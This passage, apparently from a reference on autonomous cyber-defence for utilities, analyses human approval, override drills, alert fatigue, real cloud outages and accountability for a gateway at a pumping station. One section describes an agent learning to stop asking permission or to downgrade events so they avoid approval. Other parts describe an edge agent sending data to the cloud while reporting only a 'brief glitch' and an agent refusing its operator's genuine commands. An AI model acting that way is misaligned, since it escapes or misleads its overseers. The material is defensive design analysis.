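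Reviewing actions afterward can't prevent the first mistake, so it suits actions that happen often and do little harm. If the gateway wrongly blocks the contractor for an hour, a weekly review can keep it from happening again, but a review would come too late to prevent the damage if the gateway emptied the tank.

### The 2026 dispute over approval

Security chiefs disagreed about human approval at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reported that Francis deSouza, who heads security products at Google Cloud, called human approval "too slow" for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith of Vodafone said it was not a long-term solution for large-scale operations. Shaun Khalfan said PayPal had already given it up in "some high-confidence use cases".

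By contrast, Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx said many organisations' security isn't mature enough to put AI in control. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society, a British lender, wouldn't let an agent lead his defences today, but considers it his job to make that possible later. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Khalfan was talking about selected cases and Boda about the whole defence.

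DeSouza argues that waiting does more harm when attacks are fast. If a faster attacker raises the cost of waiting from 5,000 to 50,000, the cost rule's threshold for cutting the link drops from 80% to 20,000 / 70,000, or 29%. But only about 1% of the ordinary detector's alarms are real attacks, so the gateway still shouldn't cut the link in response to one of them. Speed is a better argument for blocking an address, where a mistake does little harm. It hardly matters for reinstalling a controller's software, which takes hours anyway.

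Smith's argument depends on volume. If the gateway at each station blocks 50 addresses a day and each approval takes three minutes, an operator would spend two and a half hours a day on one station. Forty stations would take 100 hours a day, which is impractical. A request to isolate a pump might come only once a month, so volume is no reason to skip approval for it. Smith also prefers automated controls because a company can prove them over time, but a utility would need years to build up a record of real link cuts. Khalfan's "high-confidence" condition is similarly easier to meet for common actions than for rare ones.

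Yalon's objection is stronger for isolating a pump than for blocking addresses. To let the gateway block addresses, the utility mainly needs to know who connects from outside and have a quick way to lift a block. Letting it isolate a pump also requires current maintenance records, and a utility that doesn't keep them shouldn't delegate that decision. Boda's caution is reasonable for actions that could interrupt the water supply, but it isn't an argument against ordinary firewall rules, which already work without approval.

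IT Brew also reported a proposal from Randall Degges of the software company Snyk for settling such questions. A company would log each decision the AI makes, have a person judge whether they would have made the same one, and calculate a score. As the score approaches 100%, people become comfortable with removing the human.

For the gateway, this score would be as misleading as accuracy if it covered every event. A reviewer who rejected every false alarm would still agree with 99.9% of the ordinary detector's decisions. The utility should score only the actions the gateway proposes, with a separate score for each kind of action. The reviewer should also decide before seeing the gateway's choice, because otherwise agreement may mean that the reviewer followed the gateway.

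An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief raises a more basic problem. If the person repeats the machine's work, the machine saves little time, but if they don't, it is unclear what they add. At the pumping station, the operator can add information the gateway lacks. They can find out whether a strange login is genuine with a two-minute call to the contractor, without repeating the traffic analysis. When the operator has no such information and no time to get it, their approval adds very little.

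### The chance of an override in time

Kang and colleagues propose measuring oversight as a probability:

P = Pr[a qualified person overrides within τ | control state, time]

Here τ is the time limit, and the control state is how freely the device is acting at that moment. The estimate of P would come from logs of how quickly people acknowledge alerts, records of whether the override channel worked, and confirmation that someone qualified was on call.

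Suppose the utility runs 200 drills in which the gateway announces a fictitious action and an operator has ten minutes to stop it. Operators respond in time in 170 drills, or 85%. Separate records show that the override channel is available 95% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of an override in time is

0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075

or about 81%. With only 200 drills, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 85%.

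The two figures may not be independent. If the drills used the real channel, the 30 failures already include the times it was down, so multiplying by 95% counts those failures twice and the right answer is 85%. At the other extreme, the channel might fail only when an operator would have responded, which gives 80%. Dependence therefore has little effect on the average.

It matters much more during an attack, when both parts can fail together. An attacker may jam the link and flood the control centre with false alarms. *RADAMS* (2021), a proposal for managing operators' attention during such floods, models response time as depending on the operator's expertise, the alert's complexity and a stress level that changes as alerts arrive. The average also obscures differences between day and night. If operators passed 114 of 120 drills by day but only 56 of 80 at night, their overall success rate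 would be 85%, but their rate at night would be 70%. The rates during an attack and the figures for backups below are invented.

| Situation | Operator responds in time | Channel works | Override in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| At night | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| During an attack with jamming and false alarms | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| With a second channel that works 90% of the time | 85% | 99.5% | 85% |
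| With a second operator as reliable as the first | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| With both | 98% | 99.5% | 97% |

By default, Kang and colleagues would require 95% of overrides to arrive within the limit. The gateway falls short because only 170 of 200 arrived in time, and it would need 190. In this example, it reaches 95% only with both a second channel and a second operator, and only if each backup fails independently of the original. Two phones that use the same mast, or two operators dealing with the same flood of alarms, would help much less.

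The time limit for overriding the gateway must be based on how quickly a mistake could cause harm at the site. Ten minutes is ample if wrongly isolating a pump would leave the tank empty in four hours. If an abrupt stop could damage a pipe within seconds, even a well-drilled operator couldn't override it in time. The gateway should then need approval before stopping the pump, or stop it in a slower, safer way.

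An operator who can override a device may still not recognise its mistake. If operators recognise 70% of wrong actions, the chance that they override a wrong action falls from 81% to about 57%.

### Over-reliance and alarm fatigue

Summarizing earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's bad advice, for example by approving an unnecessary pump isolation. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine didn't flag.

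The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected its mistakes less often when correcting took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Refusing the gateway's request should therefore take no more effort than approving it. If approving takes one click but refusing opens a form, the utility is encouraging people to approve requests they should refuse.

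Over-reliance also varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong on easy cases, the odds of following it were about 61% lower for West Point participants than for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The plausible range is wide, from 19% to 81%, and the comparison can't show whether training or selection caused the difference.

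Some laboratory results may exaggerate how much professionals over-rely on automation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. The evidence for over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

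Controlled experiments on security alerts are harder to find. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether a higher proportion of false alarms makes people worse at judging alerts. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) described the software and the test alerts. Each alert concerned one user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, which could mean a stolen password or just a VPN. After five training examples, 51 participants each judged 50 alerts. Half the alerts were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26.

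The two groups judged about the same share of alerts correctly, 75% and 76% on average, but that doesn't make their decisions equally useful. If both groups were right about 75% of the real attacks and 75% of the false alarms, a participant in the first group would escalate about 19 real attacks and six false alarms, so 75% of the escalations would be real. A participant in the second group would escalate about five real attacks and 11 false alarms, so 33% would be real.

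If an operator with 75% accuracy checks the gateway's 100 daily false alarms and one real one, they will approve about 25 of the false alarms, and only 3% of the approved actions will respond to real attacks. That is still below the 3.8% needed to block an address, so human approval can't make up for this many false alarms.

In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) found that participants tended to treat false alarms as real, and linked this to the industry's habit of putting detection ahead of precision. They also suspected that analysts become comfortable with frequent false alarms, which help them learn what normal activity looks like. The experiment is a weak test of fatigue, though, because the median participant finished in 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert. Real security teams face many more alerts.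 *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by three measurable signs: alerts that nobody makes a decision on, harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and accuracy that falls during a shift. Fatigue begins when any of these exceeds a limit the site sets. The utility can track all three for approval requests and send fewer requests if one gets worse.

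Too few requests are also a problem, because an operator who sees one false alarm every ten days gets hardly any practice. The utility should therefore mix in staged requests, including some that the operator ought to refuse. The gateway must prevent approved staged requests from affecting the pumps.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing the machine's recommendation. Before recommending that a link be cut, the gateway could show the operator the evidence and ask for their judgment. This is too slow for emergencies that leave only seconds. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A fact the operator can check with one phone call is therefore more useful than a persuasive explanation.

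The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI be able to stay aware of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. The section "Who answers for what the device does" covers the legal duties. Awareness alone probably helps less than a better request screen, although evidence on screens for security staff is also thin. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) designed a 40-person trial of how to display an alert's reliability, but left running it to future work.

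### What operators trust

Britain's government-funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme ran from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash, which led the research, reports in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) that the teams built prototypes in which people and agents work together. Military users then tried the prototypes with different degrees of autonomy. The aim was to learn how these modes can build trust and encourage adoption.

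Frazer-Nash gives no figures for these trials. Their aim, adoption, is also a poor measure of safety, because users who accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, would count as a success. The utility would need to know how often users rejected wrong suggestions in each mode. In a February newsletter, Frazer-Nash (2025) described "Full Auto" defence as an aspiration, while the concepts it considered ready for use were meant to support human defenders.

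*CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian AI assistant for teams that defend a simulated shipping port in training exercises. The assistant removes duplicate alerts, discards those it classifies as harmless and sends the rest to the defenders' chat channel. Each message has a summary, recommended actions and the reasoning behind them, and a person decides whether to open a case. The defenders can't correct the mistake if the assistant wrongly discards an alert, so someone should check a random sample of the discarded ones.

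Mohsin and colleagues tested CyberAlly in exercises where attackers falsified depth readings and tried to disrupt a conveyor belt and an autonomous train. At first, analysts checked everything it flagged. As their trust grew, it handled routine alerts under supervision, and later it isolated equipment and blocked addresses under set rules, while major actions still needed approval. The paper reports these changes:

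| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Cases opened automatically | 10% | 75% |

These improvements are large, but they come from a simulation and don't isolate the effect of the assistant's added autonomy. The defenders may also have improved with practice. Analysts sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks, and the paper gives no count of them, although that number matters most for deciding whether CyberAlly's extra authority was justified. Trust rose while about a third of the alerts were still false, which is a little worrying. The analysts may have learned when CyberAlly was reliable, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

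Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, from the University of Southampton, asked ten people in defence and security what makes them trust automated systems. They found that some trusted a system completely, some adjusted their trust with experience, and some relied mainly on their own ability to take control. Complete trust was more common among junior staff who were used to following orders, while pilots tended to want control themselves. The researchers concluded that complete trust isn't a workable goal, because these people want and need to use their own judgment.

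Participants wanted to understand a system well enough to know when to step in. One admitted that when you are tired and overloaded, "it's just quite nice to go with it". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and most participants were talking about aircraft, vehicles and weapons. Still, the interviews suggest that a utility should ask its own operators when they would overrule the gateway, then use drills to check whether they do.

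### An agent that stops asking

De Lucia and colleagues warn that it would be undesirable if their agent Blue-17 learned that requests to its command are "generally fruitless". The danger comes from learning by reward. Suppose an agent loses one point for the time each request takes and gains ten for a useful reply. If 80% of requests get a useful reply, the agent gains an average of seven points per request. If jamming reduces that to 5%, it loses an average of half a point, so it learns to stop asking. It then can't find out when the link recovers, because it no longer sends requests.

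Jamming can teach an agent that asking permission is fruitless, but so can tired operators who ignore its requests. Refusals can have the same effect if the agent earns points for stopping attacks and none when an operator says no. A short waiting time can too. In the scenario described earlier, Blue-17 gives its command less than three seconds to reply, so if a person had to answer, nearly every request would look fruitless.

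The simplest protection is to exclude the decision to ask a person from what the agent learns. For example, a fixed rule in separate software can require a request before every pump isolation, while the agent learns only which response to propose. The gateway should record an unanswered request as a fault in the link or the staffing, not as evidence that asking is useless. It should base its waiting time on how long people take to respond in drills. When it has permission to act without waiting, it should still send the request, since this won't delay the response. It also needs to test the link regularly. After an outage, the gateway should report what it did while the link was down and return to its normal permissions.

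Rewarding the agent for asking would be a mistake, because it could earn points with needless requests and wear out the operators.

A fixed rule can still fail if the agent controls the information that triggers it. An agent that receives more reward when nobody interferes might learn to rate events as less serious, or to choose actions that don't need approval. Replaying recorded traffic after each update can reveal this. If the old version requests approval 40 times on the same traffic and the new one requests it 25 times, someone should examine the 15 missing requests before the new version gets any authority.

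## When the device is wrong, broken or attacked

An operator who finds that the gateway has blocked the contractor can't tell at first what went wrong. The gateway may have misclassified a harmless login or loaded a faulty update. An attacker may also have tricked it into blocking the contractor, or may already control it. The right response depends on which of these happened.

| What has happened | Typical signs | First response |
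|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgement | One kind of event goes wrong, usually during unusual work at the site | Undo the action, then correct the rule or supply the missing information |
| Software fault | Much or all of the traffic suffers, often just after an update | Return to the last version that worked |
| Manipulation | Blocks hit known users, on evidence that anyone could fake | Lift the blocks and stop acting on that evidence |
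| Capture | Settings change without a work order, or the gateway contacts unknown addresses | Disconnect the gateway and run the station by hand |

### The Azure outage of July 2024

An automatic defence can cause an outage after it has defeated the attack. On 30 July 2024, attackers flooded Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers web traffic from nearly 200 locations. An outage of several Microsoft services followed. Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024) reported the company's first explanation, which was that an error in its flood defences had amplified the attack. Microsoft's preliminary review, which Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024) reproduces, gives a more specific sequence:

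1. From 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, attackers sent a flood of connection requests. The automatic protection handled it with minimal effect on customers.
2. At 11:45, the protection was handing traffic back to its normal routes. At one European site a power cut had disrupted the system that controls the protection, so the routes there didn't change.
3. This alone would have done no harm. But an unrelated configuration error, unnoticed until then, sent traffic from outside Europe through the European protection as well, and the network became congested.
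4. Engineers had fixed most of the problem by 13:58. A few customers had trouble until 19:43.

"Amplified" is misleading because the flood had ended an hour before the outage began. The protection's initial decision was correct, but it couldn't withdraw that decision afterwards.

Microsoft's later timeline, in *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, explains why the last problems took so long to fix. At 16:15, engineers found a device in Europe that was still attracting traffic after the control system had told it to stop. They had the commands resent at 16:58 but couldn't reach the device. Safely removing it from the network took from 17:50 to 19:32.

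The pumping station's gateway should therefore use a local timer to end its temporary actions without an order from the control centre. The utility also needs a way to remove the gateway when it doesn't respond to commands. Microsoft planned better monitoring of protection that keeps handling traffic when its control system can't reach it. The control centre could likewise raise an alarm whenever readings still arrive from the station but the gateway has stopped responding.

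### Telling a wrong judgement from a software fault

Cloudflare, whose network filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 in which a software fault looked like thousands of bad decisions (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare scores each web request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. The scoring model reads a file of traits to consider, normally about 60. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, and it exceeded the software's limit of 200 traits.

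Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that passes requests on to websites. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. The model had produced no valid scores, so these were not misclassifications. The software should have marked the score as missing, so that customers' rules could treat it differently from a real zero.

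The first errors appeared at 11:28, but Cloudflare's engineers were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. A new version came out every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down by coincidence.

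A utility can often separate the two kinds of failure faster by replaying recorded events with known correct answers through the gateway. If the answers have changed, the software or its settings have changed. If the answers are the same as before, the gateway has more likely encountered something its rules don't cover. The test can miss faults that appear only under live conditions, such as when memory is full.

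Cloudflare sends its file to every machine within minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. That speed also spread the faulty file. Microsoft has since added test stages with longer waits to Azure Front Door, so that an incompatible configuration stops at the first stage. With 40 stations, the utility could update one gateway, wait an hour and then update the others. The other 39 would get new protection an hour late, but the delay is worth accepting to keep a faulty update from reaching them.

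Most Cloudflare customers also couldn't log in to the control panel during the outage, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. They may have needed to use the panel to switch off the rule that was blocking their visitors. The pumping station's operators likewise need to be able to lift blocks, as well as supervise, through their second connection, which the gateway doesn't control.

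### The migration that looked like ransomware

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent works as designed but mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware. The agent isolates the server where it detected the renamed files, ends users' sessions, and freezes the account that the server's software runs under.

Kang and colleagues examine the case in five steps. They establish how freely the agent was acting, whether the action was inside the operating envelope, what the records show, whether the organisation met its duties of care, and what should change. The audit gives four results:

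| Check | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The action fits the written limits | Fail, because the limits didn't include the migration |
| Evidence | At least 95% of the required records are available | Pass |
| Human override | 95% of overrides arrive within the time limit | Pass |
| Recovery | Someone has rehearsed the rollback | Pass |

Customers lost a service even though the deployment passed three of the four checks. Good records, a quick override and a rehearsed rollback can shorten such an outage, but only current information about planned work could have prevented it.

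One proposed remedy, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, works only if a migration wouldn't produce both. Mass renaming and heavy disk activity would therefore be a poor pair. Deleted backups would be a better second sign than disk activity, because a planned migration has little reason to delete them.

Undoing the three actions also takes more than reversing three settings. Reconnecting the server takes seconds, but users may have lost unsaved work, and the migration may have stopped halfway, with some files under old names and some under new ones. The rollback plan should therefore include a way to resume or cancel the interrupted job. The pumping station would have the same problem if the gateway isolated the logging computer while the contractor was moving three months of records to a new disk.

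### Provoking the device into blocking

An attacker who can't get past the gateway can try to get it to block somebody the station needs, by producing hostile-looking traffic that seems to come from that person. He might forge the sender address or produce a burst of failed logins in that person's name. An attacker on the contractor's mobile network may not need to forge anything, because he and the contractor may share an address. Falsified measurements can similarly cause a device to refuse legitimate commands, as "When a device should refuse a command" explains.

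The gateway can avoid some of this by blocking only on evidence that is hard to fake. The sender address on a single connection request is weak evidence, because a sender who doesn't need the reply can write any address on it. A completed connection is better evidence, since the sender must have received replies. Against a flood of single requests, the gateway can limit their total rate instead of blocking their sender addresses.

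Three limits contain the damage when a trick still works.

*Exempt addresses.* The gateway's permissions already exempt the control centre's address, and they should exempt its clock server too. An exempt address is useful to an attacker, so these addresses should be exempt only from automatic blocking. Commands from the control centre still need a valid signature, and the gateway can refuse individual commands.

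A cap on new blocks limits the damage an attacker can do by tricking the gateway into blocking legitimate addresses. The gateway normally blocks 50 addresses a day, or about two an hour, so a cap of 20 new blocks in any hour leaves room for a day with many more attacks. Each block ends after an hour, so the gateway never has more than 20 in force. If each wrong block costs 200, the attacker can cause at most 4,000 in damage an hour this way. But the attacker can also use up the cap with 20 disposable addresses and then attack from another one. Once the gateway reaches the cap, it should alert the operators, slow down further suspicious traffic and keep applying its fixed firewall rules.

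*Automatic expiry.* A block that ends after an hour limits the harm from a single trick, but an attacker could keep the contractor out permanently by repeating it with 24 short bursts a day. The gateway can renew blocks on unknown addresses. For anyone on the utility's list of known users, a second block within a day should go to an operator, who can phone the person.

A cap would also have limited the damage in the clock-fault case from Kang and colleagues, where the agent could lock out any number of accounts. An attacker could cause a similar burst of failed logins on purpose. With a cap of three accounts an hour, the agent would refer the fourth suspicious account to a person, and everyone else could keep working.

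A device can also wrongly reject commands from its own operator. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a home where AI agents running on a phone and two small computers controlled lights, switches and sensors. After the researchers tested the agents' shared message channel with forged messages, the coordinating agent treated everything on that channel as possibly hostile and refused the operator's genuine commands. The researchers had to confirm their identity over Telegram, a separate messaging service.

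This happened once in a small testbed, so we can't tell from it how often agents react this way. Zhan and colleagues note that conventional software wouldn't "decide" to distrust a channel because of the content of its messages. The remedy is for the gateway to check each message's signature, so that it can discard any number of forged orders and still accept genuine ones.

### When an attacker controls the device

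The worst of these failures is the subject of the FBI warning at the start of this reference, which describes state-backed attackers using unsupported firewalls and gateways to stay in networks. One compromised account can also give an attacker control of many devices. Zhan and colleagues cite a February 2026 breach in which compromised credentials exposed about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums. A utility that uses one administrator password for all 40 gateways takes the same risk.

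The utility may require an operator's approval before the gateway cuts the remote link, but if the gateway's own software enforces that rule, an attacker who captures the gateway can bypass it. Permissions enforced this way protect against mistakes, but protecting against capture requires other equipment to enforce the limits. For example, the pump controllers can refuse changes to their settings unless someone at the station turns a key.

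The message system in Zhan and colleagues' testbed accepted commands with no sender or a false sender, replays of old messages, and messages sent directly to safety-critical channels. It took about 117 milliseconds to send a command and confirm the change in the device, which is far too fast for a person to intervene. The researchers recommend separate signing keys for each agent, protection against replays and limits on which channels each agent may use, all of which are well-established techniques.

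The gateway's own reports are poor evidence about whether an attacker controls it. The utility can compare them with the log copies sent over a one-way link, with the pumps' actual behaviour, and with the provider's record of where the gateway has been connecting. If these disagree, the response might go as follows:

1. Someone at the station takes over the pumps and disconnects the gateway.
2. The control centre cancels the gateway's keys, so that other stations ignore its messages.
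3. Staff copy its memory and storage, because reinstalling the software would destroy the evidence.
4. They reinstall it from a clean copy that includes the missing security update. Without the update, the attacker can return the same way.
5. They change every password and key that the gateway held.
6. The gateway goes back into service in shadow mode and has to earn its authority again.

Physical disconnection matters because a captured gateway may report that it has shut down when it hasn't.

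### When the link drops or switches

A gateway with a backup connection can be unreachable while it changes to the backup. Zhan and colleagues switched off the phone's Wi-Fi and measured 35.7 seconds until the agent could communicate over a cable. Restoring the network and its encrypted tunnel took nearly all of that time. Reconnecting to the message system took about 0.009 seconds, so faster messaging software would hardly help. The researchers consider 35.7 seconds an upper bound because the cable connection was a developers' tool and a phone would normally switch to a mobile network.

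An agent like Blue-17, which waited less than three seconds for a reply from its command, would treat every change of connection as a loss of contact, even if the delay was only ten seconds. The pumping station's gateway has wider permissions during an outage, so the utility has to define when an outage begins. A threshold of two minutes without contact on either connection would exclude most changeovers. An attacker could jam the link for 90 seconds at a time to stop the wider permissions from ever applying, so the gateway should also count the total time without contact over the last half hour.

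Zhan and colleagues suggest postponing safety-critical actions when the network is unstable, because nobody can monitor them. This is sensible for a planned restart but would be a bad rule for defence in general, because an attacker could disarm the gateway by interfering with its radio. A time limit on the delay avoids this, and the gateway can store a signed record of anything it does while the network is unstable.

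### Failing open or failing closed

When the gateway breaks, traffic either passes unchecked (it fails open) or stops (it fails closed). An attacker therefore has a reason to crash it in either case, to get in if it fails open or to cut the station off if it fails closed. The utility can choose either behavior for each kind of traffic, and it should distinguish a broken detector from a gateway that has stopped working.

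| Traffic | The detector fails but the gateway still runs | The whole gateway fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | Accept signed commands for routine pumping, refuse changes to settings | Stop them and run the pumps from the station |
| Safety alarms | Let them through | Send them by a separate route |
| Current readings | Let them through to the control centre only | Store them at the station |
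| Files and all other outgoing data | Hold them | Stop them and keep the originals |

*Commands* can fail closed if somebody can reach the station in time. In the earlier example, the tank holds 400 cubic metres and shouldn't drop below 200. The pumps add 40 an hour and the town uses 50. If the pumps keep running on their last settings, the utility has

(400 − 200) / (50 − 40) = 20 hours

If they have stopped, it has only 200 / 50 = 4 hours. Failing closed is acceptable in both cases if a technician lives an hour away. If a winter storm can close the road for a day, the station also needs a float switch that starts a pump at a low level without an outside command.

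Alarms should never depend on the gateway alone. A simple transmitter on a mobile network, wired directly to the float switch, can send "tank low" even when the gateway is down. The control centre should also treat silence from the gateway as an alarm. If the gateway normally reports every minute, five missed reports are a good reason to call someone.

*Outgoing data* should fail closed, since the station keeps the originals. At 5 MB a day, 1 GB of spare storage holds 200 days of readings. While the data is blocked, the operators stop receiving readings from the tank, which is another reason for the separate alarm.

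Software can fail open even if nobody chose that behavior. Zhan and colleagues sent one of their agents 109 KB of sensor data, more than its local model could process. The agent's software passed the work to an AI company's cloud service without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers discovered the transfer from network lookups. An attacker could overload a local model to push private data out of the building. The gateway's list of permitted destinations should therefore exclude cloud AI services, even if the analysis then fails.

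A gateway without power can't follow a table of rules, so its wiring determines what happens to traffic. Some network devices have a bypass switch that joins the two sides of the network when the power fails, so all traffic fails open. The utility should test what its gateway does by cutting its power during planned maintenance.

### Rehearsed rollback

Kang and colleagues would require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a written fallback for every high-impact one. The plan states what must be true before and after, what depends on the equipment, who has the necessary permissions, the order of the steps and how to check the result. For an isolated pump controller, the steps might be:

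1. Confirm that nobody is working on the pump.
2. Compare the controller's program and settings with a saved copy.
3. Reconnect the controller and check that its readings are current.
4. Start the pump slowly, to avoid a pressure surge.
5. Confirm that the pressure and the tank level change as expected.

The utility should time the whole sequence. If both pumps have stopped, the tank allows four hours. If it takes 30 minutes to notice the problem and two hours to get a technician to the station, an hour and a half is left for the rollback. If a rehearsal takes longer, or fails, Kang and colleagues would suspend the device's authority for that action until a new test succeeds.

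Restoring an earlier configuration is often the fastest repair, even before anyone understands the fault. Cloudflare's engineers stopped producing new files and put an old, working one in place at 14:30, which restored most traffic. So many customers then tried to log in at once that the control panel slowed down again for almost an hour. To avoid a similar overload, a station that reconnects after an outage should send its stored data gradually.

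A gateway can also restore itself. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 30 September 2026 in which an overloaded control system left some gateways unable to fetch their configuration after an update. After trying for about 30 minutes, they loaded the last working version from their own storage and reconnected. The pumping station's gateway also needs to store a working configuration locally, because its link is unreliable.

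The last working configuration can be unsafe. It may still allow access for a contractor who left last week, and an attacker might deliberately cause a fault so that the gateway reverts to it. The gateway should therefore keep its list of cancelled keys and accounts separate from its configurations and apply that list to whichever configuration it loads. A configuration should also count as working only if someone has tested it, because an attacker's changes can load without error.

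Automatic recovery can make an outage worse. One day earlier, servers behind Microsoft's AI services in Sweden became overloaded and couldn't connect to their database. Their health check required that connection, so the system kept restarting them, which left even fewer servers to do the work. The trouble began at 10:03. Engineers removed the requirement at 15:40, and the service had recovered by 15:58. If the gateway's health check required contact with the control centre, the gateway would restart repeatedly during every link failure, when the station depends on it most.

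### Returning to a known secure state

Rollback usually starts after someone notices a problem. Finner and colleagues propose that a system should also return regularly to a state its vendor has declared secure, such as its original condition. In OpPic, their steering application, a small program beside each component triggers a restart from a clean copy when a timer expires and the conditions are right. The new copy can include the latest security updates, so the restart can also install them.

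A system that restarts components periodically can restart each one every time, or only if its measured health hasn't been at its best during the last period. Restarting only on poor health causes fewer interruptions, but malware that doesn't disturb the measurements can stay indefinitely, and only restarting every time removes malware that nobody has detected.

How much regular restarts from a clean copy help depends on how easily the attacker can return. Malware that arrives at a random moment lasts 12 hours on average if the gateway restarts every 24 hours, and 30 minutes if it restarts every hour. But if a restart takes two minutes and the attacker gets back in through the same flaw ten minutes later, he controls the gateway for 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the time, even with hourly restarts. Fixing the flaw would help far more than restarting more often. Restarting also doesn't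 remove malware that is already in the copy the gateway restarts from.

The pumping station's gateway also needs to keep some information in separate storage and check it after each restart. If a restart erased the block that protects a technician working inside a pump, the gateway might accept a remote start. If it erased the record of which numbered commands the gateway had already accepted, an attacker could send an old one again. The stored list should be short and in a fixed format, since anything that survives the restart could also carry an attacker's changes.

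A second gateway could take over during the restart, provided that it works. In the September 2026 incident, Microsoft's update system marked some restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routes, then restarted their partners, so neither gateway in a pair could carry traffic. The station should restart the second gateway only after a test reading has reached the control centre through the first and a reply has come back.

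If the device restarts more often when the risk rises, an attacker could also force extra restarts by triggering false alarms, so the utility should set a minimum interval. Finner and colleagues' software is still a proof of concept, and they say that systems that have to remember their state must be designed for restarts from the beginning. For the gateway, a cautious start would be one restart a week, at a quiet hour, with a full tank and nobody working on the pumps. The operator could postpone it by a day at most.

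## Who answers for what the device does

One night the link to the pumping station fails, and at two in the morning the gateway isolates a pump controller. Both detectors have flagged the controller's program as unfamiliar, the tank is full and the other pump works, so the gateway's rules allow it to act alone. But the program is unfamiliar only because the contractor updated it the previous afternoon, and nobody entered the work in the maintenance record. The gateway should reconnect the controller after half an hour, but it doesn't because the maker's latest software update broke the timer.

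The remaining pump adds 20 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 50, so the full tank of 1,000 reaches its minimum of 200 after

(1,000 − 200) / (50 − 20) ≈ 26.7 hours

The link comes back at ten in the morning, and an alert reaches the company that monitors the gateway for the utility. Nobody there opens the alert. Before dawn the next day the tank drops below 200, and the utility has to restrict the town's supply to protect the fire reserve.

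Nobody approved this false block, but four parties could have prevented the damage. The utility's maintenance staff could have recorded the update, and the maker could have tested the timer. Either the monitoring company or the utility's control-room supervisor could have acted on the alert or the falling tank level in the almost 19 hours after the link was back, which was most of the time the pump was off.

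### When the device acts before anyone can approve

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, call the underlying problem a "governance latency gap". It arises when safe operation needs action faster than people can judge it, authorise it or hold anyone accountable for it. They argue that four assumptions behind current rules then fail:

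- A person makes an accountable decision. At machine speed, the device acts within limits that designers, vendors and operators set earlier.
- Escalation is a procedure that people follow. A device can block or reroute traffic before anyone has warned the other organisations it affects.
- People can follow a decision while it happens. In practice, investigators have to reconstruct it from records.
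- Responsibility stays within one territory. Isolating equipment in one country can disrupt a grid in the next.

In one scenario, a defensive agent in an electrical substation detects what appear to be malicious commands to protective relays and classifies them as an attack with high confidence. Within milliseconds it isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks outside addresses and sets up decoys. It needs a person's authorisation to change the relays' protection logic or operate switches, but no operator has approved the actions it took, which may disrupt a neighbouring grid.

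Yazdinejad and colleagues invented the scenario, and they acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual. They offer no measurements showing that a cyberattack on a substation requires a response within milliseconds. Protective relays do need to react that fast to electrical faults, but they follow fixed rules, which the paper doesn't count as agentic. An eight-hour outage caused the gap at the pumping station, and a slower attack wouldn't have closed it.

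The paper proposes four principles. The operator writes down an "autonomy envelope" of permitted actions, forbidden equipment, time limits and safe fallback states. The device passes the decision to a person when it crosses set thresholds. Third parties can audit its decisions, and neighbouring operators agree in advance how to notify one another. The second principle has a formula:

escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

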